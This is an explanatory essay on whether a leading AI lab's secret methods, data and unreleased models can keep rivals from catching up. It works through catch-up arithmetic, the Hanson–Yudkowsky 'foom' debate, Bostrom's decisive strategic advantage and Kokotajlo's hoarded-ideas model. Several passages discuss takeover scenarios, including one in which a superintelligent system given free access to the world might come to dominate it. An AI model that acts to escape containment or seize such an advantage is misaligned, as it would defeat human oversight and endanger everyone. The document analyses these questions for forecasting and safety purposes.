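# Project-specific AI progress and whether a leading lab can escape catch-up by rivals

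## What does it mean for an AI lab to be ahead, and which parts of a lead can rivals buy?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models, and a larger number of companies trail them. The project with the most capable AI is the leader, and any project behind it is a follower. Some of a leader's advantage comes from purchasable inputs, which any project with enough money can obtain, such as chips, cloud computing, licensed data and paid access to other companies' models. The rest comes from project-specific progress, which is improvement due to techniques, data or know-how that exist only inside one project and that nobody sells. Forecasters and economists disagree about whether project-specific progress can keep a leader ahead for good. The answer affects how much power a single project could gather and how long a leader could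 slow down without losing its lead.

Suppose a lab secretly finds a training method that halves the computation it needs to produce a model of a given ability. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers efficiency gains of this kind, often of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and very occasionally about 10×. How much of an advantage does the halving give the lab, and how long does it last?

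### Putting methods and chips on one scale

Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that yield the same capability from less computation. Despite the name, it can come more from data than from model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, while newer model designs improved it only 3.7-fold.

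Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If two labs have identical chips but one has methods three times as efficient, that lab has three times the effective compute, as if it had three times the chips. The other lab can therefore catch up by tripling its chips, without learning anything about the better methods. Similarly, a secret method that halves the computation needed is worth as much as doubling the chips, so rivals can match it for the price of those extra chips.

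That price can be high. Magic, a small American developer, has not published its training recipe in full. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), with about one-fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. A larger run cost about $4 million, and Magic projects that an equally capable model would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. The comparison covers only open models, not the unpublished methods of the largest labs.

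How long the lead lasts depends on how fast everyone else is improving. In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, one researcher's personal best guess is that better methods and data bring a gain of around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A rival that improves tenfold a year makes up a factor of 2 in log 2 / log 10 of a year, or 3.6 months. At twofold a year it needs twelve months, and at fiftyfold about two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of fourfold to eightfold a year from Meta's LLaMA models, which would make the secret worth a lead of four to six months. Growth in chips shortens all of these times. If computing capacity also doubles every six months, as the economist Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the 3.6 months becomes a little over two.

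The leader also keeps improving, so the method gives it a constant head start of that length for as long as the method stays secret and the general pace of progress stays the same. A published method gives no head start, however good it is. For example, the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits Muon, a published procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with a gain of about 2× by itself.

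### What money can obtain

Six inputs go into a frontier model, and hardly any of them falls wholly on one side.

| Input | What a rival can buy or get free | What stays inside one project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors, rented cloud computing | Skill at keeping very large training runs stable |
| Energy | Power contracts, generators, sites | Almost nothing |
| Data | Licensed text and code, practice tasks made by contractors | Records of customers' use, recipes for filtering and mixing |
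| Staff | Researchers' time | What a team knows together |
| Methods | Published papers, open code | Unpublished techniques and the results of failed experiments |
| Earlier models | Paid access, open-weight downloads | Unreleased models |

Rivals can buy chips, but supply is short and governments restrict who may buy them. In older estimates from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to high-end chips, and the company made up part of the shortfall with more efficient training methods. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

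Money is also unevenly distributed, and it is not the only constraint. Fortune (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, but it also quotes an investment strategist who counts power generation among China's advantages. Data centers and power plants take time to build, so a rival that can pay for them today may still have to wait. "Purchasable" is therefore best read as "obtainable without the leader's secrets", even if obtaining the input takes time.

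Staff are an unusual case because a lab that hires a rival's researcher buys labor and often some of the rival's project-specific progress too. The researcher remembers what worked and what did not, and may use that knowledge even if the employment contract forbids it.

Vendors sell raw data but mostly not finished data. According to the Epoch AI post, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. But two labs can license the same text and get very different value from it. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, treat pruning existing data and generating synthetic data as a separate channel of algorithmic improvement. A lab can keep its pruning rules as secret as its code.

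An earlier model helps build the next one, most directly through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Epoch AI post gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the teacher's training budget. Rivals can buy access to a leader's released models, but not to the ones it holds back. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show an internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2, the newest model it sells.

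### Secret, or merely hard to reproduce

Labs behave as if they have secrets worth keeping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation group, had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even a model's scores can be sensitive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic released its own loss curve twelve days later. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model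 capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data.

However, secrecy is only one reason a rival may not benefit from a method. A rival can know what the leader does and still fail to get the same result.

A rival may know about a technique but lack the computing power to benefit much from it. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory inside a language model, appeared in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson and colleagues measured a combined gain of about 3.5× from three techniques that work at any size, using a model of 165 million parameters, and put the gains from techniques that need scale at 10× to 50× or more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing resources more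 than it has helped small developers. Effective compute is also harder to define when the efficiency multiplier depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a known design might be worth 1.1× in a run of 10^20 operations and 4× in one of 10^25. A follower with few chips could read every detail of that design and gain almost nothing, but it could buy more chips.

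Rivals also lack the results of experiments the leader has already run, and money helps less here. Magic's efficiency came from tens of separate changes whose gains multiplied. To judge each change, its engineers train three models spanning a hundredfold range of computation, since many tweaks that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones. Their first attempts at scaling up "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and they had to fix bugs and stabilize the whole system before any of the changes mattered. A rival with the finished recipe would skip most of the search, but it would still have to do much of the debugging and would not know which plausible ideas Magic had tried and dropped. Some of this knowledge is tacit judgment about which small-scale results will hold up in larger models, and it spreads mainly when researchers change labs.

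How long the halving method keeps a lab ahead depends on the kind of method it is. If it is a trick that fits on one page, a single departing employee can end the lead. If it works only in enormous training runs, a leak helps rivals who can afford such runs but does little for the rest. How much of a leader's efficiency is strictly secret is an empirical question, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in training computation far outweighs company-specific technique at the frontier.

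### Three ways to measure a lead

Gan distinguishes three measures of a lead. "Six months ahead" gives only one of them, and a rival or a government would want to know the other two. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, on a stated scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

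Gan's worked case shows how the capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time differ. Capability is measured on an index from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader is at 0 and the follower is at about −0.058, so the capability gap is about 0.058. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. The catch-up time is twelve months.

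Why twice as long? The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion, the spread of the leader's techniques by any route, willing or not. In Gan's model diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, and at the start it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, and a fixed share of a shrinking gap is a shrinking amount. The follower has less and less to copy and covers the last stretch mostly by its own slow research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed a, the gap is G and diffusion closes a share δ of it per month, then

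catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

The twelve-month figure comes from a fuller version in which the follower's research also speeds up as its chips multiply and its models improve. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from an existing forecasting scenario and solved for the rate of diffusion that fits them, so the 81 percent follows from those guesses and nobody has measured it. The mechanism does not depend on the exact percentage.

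If the same follower, still six months behind, buys enough computing power to match the leader, its catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4. Two followers with the same calendar lag can therefore pose very different threats to a leader considering a pause. Chan told a US House committee that China's top models trail American ones by several months or more. That is a calendar lag, and the time a leader could safely pause may be shorter or longer.

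Confusing the capability gap with the calendar lag is another error, because the same gap represents less time when progress is faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, on a scale where lower scores are better. Scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A follower 0.02 behind would be about eleven months behind at the old pace, but a little under seven weeks behind at the new one.

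The apparent size of a lead also depends on the metric. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look nearly equal on pretraining loss alone, despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training.

### Staying ahead and dominating

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try. Escaping catch-up is a weaker condition, because it requires only that no follower ever draws level. A lab could stay six months ahead of its rivals for decades and still be constrained by courts, customers and a government with military power.

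*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), describes a case between the two, in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself. In that case, wider use brings in data and income, and the income pays for more hardware, until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Sytsma contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, which is temporary.

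## Could one project improve faster than the rest of the world combined?

The idea that a single project could outpace everyone else is older than today's AI labs. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began arguing about it on their shared blog. They debated it in person in 2011, and the exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a jump in one AI's ability, over weeks or even hours, that would leave it "way the hell smarter than anything else around".

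Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky pictured one AI, "a brain in a box in a basement", coming to out-think humanity. Hanson pictured AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy all improving together, with no single part able to produce the growth alone.

### A few insights, reinvested

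Yudkowsky thought that only a few deep insights separated the AI of 2008 from a superhuman one. He usually estimated about ten, and sometimes just one or two important ones. He also thought hardware was hardly an obstacle, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. If so, a small team with the right ideas would need to buy very little, and nearly all of its advantage would be project-specific.

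In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky analyzed how these gains would compound in terms of returns on investment. He asked how much ability an AI gains from a given amount of thinking, and whether it can use that ability to make itself smarter still. If each improvement lets the AI find another half as large, the improvements add up to only twice the first one, and the process dies out. If each improvement leads to another 1.1 times as large, the total grows until something else stops it. Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve of returns and state which historical observations would refute it.

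A whole industry can reinvest its gains, so compounding alone does not favor one project. Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay with the project that made them because AI designs varied so much. He could not imagine any two of the systems he had seen at conferences on general AI exchanging what they had learned. He also thought a change to one system's source code would be little use to a system built on different code. Each project would therefore keep the compounding gains from its own discoveries. By 2011 he was less confident in this argument, noting that chess programs had gained from shared techniques, but he still held to its conclusion.

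### Bostrom's frontrunner

Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals optimization power (the work going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is to make). At first, people do this work. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of it, so each gain in its ability also increases the work going into the next gain.

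Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works out what follows once the system does essentially all the work on itself. If I is its intelligence, R(I) its recalcitrance at that level and A a constant, then

rate of improvement = A × I / R(I).

If recalcitrance stays constant, doubling the system's intelligence doubles its rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the rate quadruples, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the rate stays constant.

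Bostrom mentioned Moore's law, the decades-long rise in the power of computer chips, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. But he acknowledged that chipmakers were also spending more and more on research. Hoffman concludes that the record is ambiguous, since the extra research may explain the acceleration.

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the period in which a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the gap between the leading project and the next one. He thought the takeoff would probably last between minutes and years, and that decades were less likely. To estimate the gap, he looked at when different countries developed nuclear weapons and rockets, and found that they were years or decades apart. A project with a two-year lead would finish a two-week takeoff before its rival started, but would go through most of a twenty-year takeoff alongside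 it. Bostrom concluded that, unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand, one of them would probably go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The historical gaps are an unreliable guide because they depend on how hard the second country tried. The first American and Soviet atomic tests were four years apart, but the two countries' first satellites were four months apart.

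Hoffman adds two conditions. Self-improvement must be the fastest way for an AI to get better, since an AI that could improve faster by trading would stay tied to the wider economy. The leader must also keep its methods secret. If projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can put together a cutting-edge AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner becomes unlikely.

### Hanson's reply

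Hanson read Bostrom's book in 2014 and thought it assumed the point in dispute. He asked how one small project could innovate so much faster than everyone else combined, when the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can. Bostrom's graph of the takeoff shows humanity's combined ability as a flat line at its present level. Hanson took this to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve while the project improves rapidly.

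Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules that each handle a particular kind of job, and a generally capable system probably needs thousands of good modules. To become a far better innovator than the rest of the world, a project would need far better versions of thousands of them. Hanson thought this was too much for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.

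Hanson doubted that a better overall design could improve all the modules at once. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more, and most advances in software came when cheaper hardware made old ideas practical. He also doubted that a project could get ahead by specializing in innovation itself. He thought there was little useful general theory of innovation, so to learn much better, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

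Feedback does not help the leader much either if outsiders also benefit. Better software makes the next piece of software easier for everyone to write. A project could cut itself off to stop others from building on its gains, but it would then lose revenue it needed to grow.

Hanson compared the runaway project to a blacksmith who forges an industry and threatens the town with it, which is what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He made an exception for software copies of the human brain. A nearly working copy would be of little use, so the first team to get one fully working could make a sudden gain.

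### How lumpy is innovation?

Much of the disagreement is about lumpiness, meaning the share of progress that comes in a few large jumps. Hanson gave his evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts. He said that in every academic field, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. He added that the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with even the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for seventy years.

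Citations are a weak measure here because they count how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves a system. Hanson acknowledged that fields might differ in some more fundamental way. He said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

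AI labs' experience fits Hanson's general picture, but it makes a lead more plausible than he suggests. Most of the efficiency gains that Amodei described are small, but one of the very rare tenfold gains has the same effect as about thirteen of the common 1.2× gains combined. If the field as a whole improves tenfold a year, a lab that alone makes such a discovery is a year ahead until rivals learn the secret. Hanson's evidence is therefore strong against a takeover within weeks but much weaker against a one-year lead.

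### Could other teams catch the foremost one?

The argument between Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding is more directly about competing teams. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor argues that AI might go from below human ability to far above it in well under a year. Gloor imagines a hundred software copies of each of the most productive AI scientists, running fast enough to do years of research in weeks.

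Gloor says little about rivals. The main point is that a leader that keeps the first superintelligent system off the internet would limit the system's effect on the world and give other, perhaps less careful, teams time to catch up. The closer the race, the more tempting it is to risk giving the system more access. In this account, followers catch up because the leader is cautious, and an AI with free access to the world might eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage.

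In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding replied that one team's system is unlikely to be much more competent across the board than competing teams' systems, let alone those of the rest of the economy combined. Vinding compares expecting such a jump to expecting a Bugatti to turn up in the Stone Age. People already use their best computers to design the next ones, and the result has been gradual growth. Faster thinking would do little to speed up the mining, refining and transport that new hardware depends on.

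Vinding's test case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with less than a day of practice at each. It relied on decades of earlier work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. Its lead over existing programs was also limited. In a hundred games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72, and Stockfish's developer pointed out that the match used a year-old version of Stockfish on poor hardware.

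Vinding's points about mining and transport are good reasons to doubt that any project could grow explosively. They are weaker evidence that followers can catch up, because slow supply chains hold back leaders and followers alike. If nobody can get more chips, a secret way of using them better may even matter more. The point about competing teams is more relevant. Vinding supports it by arguing that technology draws on contributions from the whole economy, so nobody knows how to make more than a tiny part of it. This is convincing for inputs that a project can buy, but it doesn't settle what happens with methods that one team keeps to itself.

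### How the predictions have fared

Events since 2008 have contradicted parts of both views. Hanson expected a capable AI to need a huge number of separately developed parts, which was one reason he admired Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Modern AI systems don't use Cyc, and most share one general design, the transformer, which handles text, speech and images. With enough data and computation, a single network has learned many of the skills that Hanson expected people to build piece by piece.

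Yudkowsky did not foresee how much computation this would take. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, used existing techniques. It stood out because its makers ran it on graphics chips, which allowed a far larger network. Over the next eight years, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, while one standard measure of algorithmic efficiency improved 44-fold. A small group with few computers could not have kept up. The leading AI companies now spend billions, and several have advanced close together, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had imagined one project going ahead alone.

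The 2023 blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions from their debate for which strong evidence was already available. It gives Hanson a slight edge overall.

| What Yudkowsky expected | Verdict | Scorer's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc would not lead to AI | Yudkowsky right | Language models far surpass it without using it |
| AI would arrive before software copies of brains | Yudkowsky slightly ahead | Brain copies look as distant as in 2008 |
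| AIs would struggle to exchange what they had learned | Hanson right | Developers routinely adapt and combine trained networks |
| One project's improvements would rarely help another | Hanson right | A better transformer helps many kinds of system |
| Algorithms would matter far more than computing power | Hanson right | Nearly all progress needed more computation |
| Knowledge built up by humans would matter little | Unclear | A Go program learned without human games, but language models train on human writing |
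| A few big insights would be enough | Depends on the reading | Recent progress looks like many small gains, though the designs are simple |

The verdicts on exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements matter most for whether rivals can catch up. Based on the history of other technologies, Hanson expected AI designs to converge, which he thought would make improvements easier to share. Early cars, for instance, came in many forms, including steam-powered ones, before makers settled on one. AI designs did converge, so a technique that works in one lab will usually work in another lab that learns of it.

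Commenters disputed several of the verdicts. On the exchange of knowledge, some pointed out that developers usually train each new language model from scratch. Averaging the parameters of two models works only if they started from the same point and shared their early training. Otherwise, one commenter argued, a developer can only train one model on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. This is a fair point about Yudkowsky's prediction, but a follower can use distillation instead of merging its model with the leader's.

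Another commenter thought the scorer had misread Yudkowsky on shared improvements. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that rewrites itself, and the closest modern equivalent is a model's trained parameters, not the published design of the transformer. If one model learns to reason better, others do not improve as a result. On this reading, Yudkowsky's prediction still stands, although the leader would have to stop others from stealing its parameters or imitating its outputs.

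In response to the verdict on computing power, one commenter argued that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would speed up progress more than sending today's chips, because researchers' time, not hardware, had been the main bottleneck. The scorer would also have sent papers, choosing the 2017 one that introduced the transformer, but maintained that nothing important had worked without large amounts of computation. The commenter also observed that the richest organizations do not simply dominate AI, and that technology companies with enough expertise can usually find the money to get near the frontier. This observation supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge is scarcer than hardware, but it also counts against a runaway leader, because several companies evidently have the knowledge.

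A more basic objection is that the predictions were too vague to score. One reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* remarked that if people still argue over how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology. Yudkowsky has since said that the success of simple, general systems such as GPT-3 bore out his side of the debate, but the scorer searched the text and found no clear prediction of that success.

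One commenter was willing to judge only two matters, giving Yudkowsky the clear advantage on very general designs and how soon AI would arrive, and Hanson the clear advantage on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This is probably the fairest summary. In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. But he was right about the kind of organization that would build advanced AI, and such an organization buys much of what it needs from suppliers who also serve its rivals.

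### Adding secrets to what everyone knows

Hanson asked about a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, but today's leading labs are much larger. If research output were proportional to resources, a project with a thousandth of the world's total would have to be 999 times as productive per unit of resources as everyone else to match their combined output. For Google, which has an estimated 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, the figure is less than six.

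A leading lab can stay ahead without improving faster than the rest of the world combined. It can use the papers and open code that everyone else publishes, and add the work it keeps to itself. Daniel Kokotajlo later based a model of hoarded ideas on this asymmetry. Hanson's argument is a good objection to the scenario where a small project takes over the world within weeks, since that project would have to outpace everyone else combined, but not to the scenario where a leader only stays ahead of each rival.

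Suppose, for illustration, that published research makes everyone's methods eight times as efficient each year, and that the leader's secret research multiplies its own efficiency by a further 1.25. The leader then improves tenfold a year and its rivals eightfold. The rest of the world supplies nine-tenths of the leader's progress on a logarithmic scale, but the leader's advantage grows by a quarter every year. After five years, its methods are about three times as efficient as its rivals'.

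After five years in which no secret leaked and no rival made a private discovery, the leader would have a threefold advantage, but at the leader's pace that is a calendar lag of just under six months. A rival whose secret research was equally productive would never fall behind. If every secret reached the rivals after one year, the leader's advantage would stay at about 1.25×, a lag of roughly five weeks.

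## Does a head start grow or shrink when everyone speeds up?

The five-week lag in that example stays constant only while the general pace of progress does. If AI makes all research faster, a leader will find secrets faster, but its rivals will also need less time to close any given gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, first argued that this would help the leader overall, but later found a mistake in his argument.

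### Thirty years ahead in 1910

The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with growth spread over years and across many projects. Forecasters call this a soft takeoff, and many inferred that no single project could dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's prediction but gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

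The argument begins with military history. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. A great power that had got 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered the world. No power conquered it, because several great powers stayed close in military capability and kept one another in check.

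If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between three years and about four months. A lead of that length should then be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long already.

Kokotajlo next argued that such a lead would tend to grow. In this toy model, each project can use every public discovery plus its own hoard of discoveries that it keeps from others. The project with the biggest hoard has access to the most ideas, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If access to more ideas makes research faster, the leader adds to its hoard faster than the runner-up does.

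For this to work, the hoard has to stay secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only slightly, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo also assumed that investors, a parent company or a government would support the project for about five years without sales, which Christiano disputed.

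During the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its secrets better, since it is far smaller than a national economy and would need to guard them for only a few years.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. By then, according to the essay, six months is worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. This looks like a slip, because six months at 10 to 100 times the old pace is worth only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

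The historical comparison has other weaknesses. The 30-year figure is based on great powers, and an AI company is a much smaller part of the world than Germany was, so it might need a far longer lead. A country moved back in time would also lose its trading partners, and the tanks of 1939 might have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910. Better technology also does not guarantee control. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, when most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

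### Ten ideas, measured in years

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument, which had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time.

Suppose the leader has ten ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals gain five new ideas a year, they need two years to gain ten, so the leader is two years ahead. If AI raises the pace to fifty ideas a year, the same ten ideas put the leader 0.2 years ahead, or about ten weeks. The lead shrinks even though none of the ideas have leaked. The leader would need a hundred such ideas to be two years ahead at the new pace.

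The original argument started from leads that are common today and concerned whether a project could keep them for a few years. But keeping a three-year lead while everything speeds up tenfold means accumulating ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. A leader has other advantages, such as attracting talent and lobbying for rules that hinder competitors, but these would have to be very strong to offset this difficulty.

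How much the lead shrinks depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets. Kokotajlo considered two cases.

In one scenario, every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, and its speed depends on how many ideas it has. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader has 120 ideas, the follower has 100 and both totals grow by 10 percent a year, the follower is 1.9 years behind. When the follower reaches 1,000 ideas, the leader has 1,200, so the lead has grown from 20 ideas to 200 but is still 1.9 years.

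The same thing happens if growth accelerates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies whose growth rates rise in proportion to their size. With no trade or copying between them, the largest eventually produces almost all of the world's output. Suppose one economy has an output of 100 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, and another has an output of 80 and initially grows at 8 percent. After nine years their outputs are 1,000 and about 286. The larger economy has gone from 1.25 times the size of the smaller one to 3.5 times, but the smaller one has stayed two and a half years behind. A leader can therefore become far more powerful than a follower without getting any further ahead in time.

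In Kokotajlo's second case, 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, so most of the acceleration helps the leader and its rivals equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in progress, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

A follower with only the public ideas has 90 for every 100 the leader has. If the number of ideas doubles every two years, the follower needs 3.6 months to go from 90 to 100. If it doubles ten times as fast, the follower needs 11 days. If 30 percent of the leader's ideas are private rather than 10 percent, the follower is about a year behind at the slower pace and a little over five weeks behind at the faster one.

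Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. But by the 30-year standard, that share may not be enough. According to Forethought, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so if ideas grow at the same rate as output, a 30-year lead is a lead of one doubling. A leader has that lead over a follower with only public ideas when half of the leader's ideas are private. The leader would then have found as much by itself as everyone else had published, which is close to the requirement that Hanson thought no small project could meet. If only 30 percent of its ideas are private, the leader is about half a doubling ahead, or about 15 years at the industrial-era growth rate.

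### Does power depend on ideas or on time?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a project's lead in ideas, not its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called the original model "a bit janky" for assuming otherwise.

In the 2019 argument, the lead a project needs gets shorter in proportion as progress speeds up, which already implies that leads should be measured in ideas. At five ideas a year, a 30-year lead is 150 ideas. At fifty ideas a year, the required lead falls to three years, which is also 150 ideas. A leader with ten secrets is equally far from dominance at either pace, so the general speed-up has not weakened it. The error was to treat a three-year lead today, which is only 15 ideas, as if it were a three-year lead later. Kokotajlo said that historical data could support measuring leads in ideas if the number of years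 needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but did not have such data.

Another commenter argued that the leader might accumulate those ideas more easily as research speeds up, because leaks and spying depend on social arrangements that change slowly. If every secret gets out after a year, a lab that makes ten discoveries a year has about ten secrets at any time, and a lab that makes a hundred has about a hundred. Both stay a year ahead, but the faster lab's lead contains ten times as many discoveries. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader but was no longer sure they would outweigh the automatic shrinkage of its lead. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

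In 2025 Kokotajlo debated leaks again, with Davidson, in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo said that people would still copy products at human speed. He added that if one country were progressing a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress in military technology, and its rivals' copies would be obsolete before they were finished. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because the rivals also have AI and start with clues, such as a finished product they can take apart.

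It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining a follower without comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining one whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if every country had its own superintelligent workforce. Davidson accepted that a follower six months behind in a very fast takeoff might copy too slowly to catch up, at least until progress slowed again. They agreed, in effect, that the speed of copying depends on how good the follower's own AI is, so a small lead is easier to lose than a large one.

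Some evidence from outside AI companies supports the idea that secrecy helps the leader. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports about 2.3 times as many new records in periods when participants could see the best solution so far as in periods when they could not. It also finds that those who hold the record keep breaking it at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fall steeply. Secrecy thus widens the gap, but it also slows progress at the frontier because nobody else is building on the leader's work, so the leader gives up improvements that outsiders would have made.

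### A follower that copies and invents

Gan combines copying and independent research in one equation. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

follower's progress per month = a + δ × G.

If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where the follower moves as fast as the leader. Copying alone can never put the follower in front, because it fades as the gap closes. As long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower gets closer but does not overtake it.

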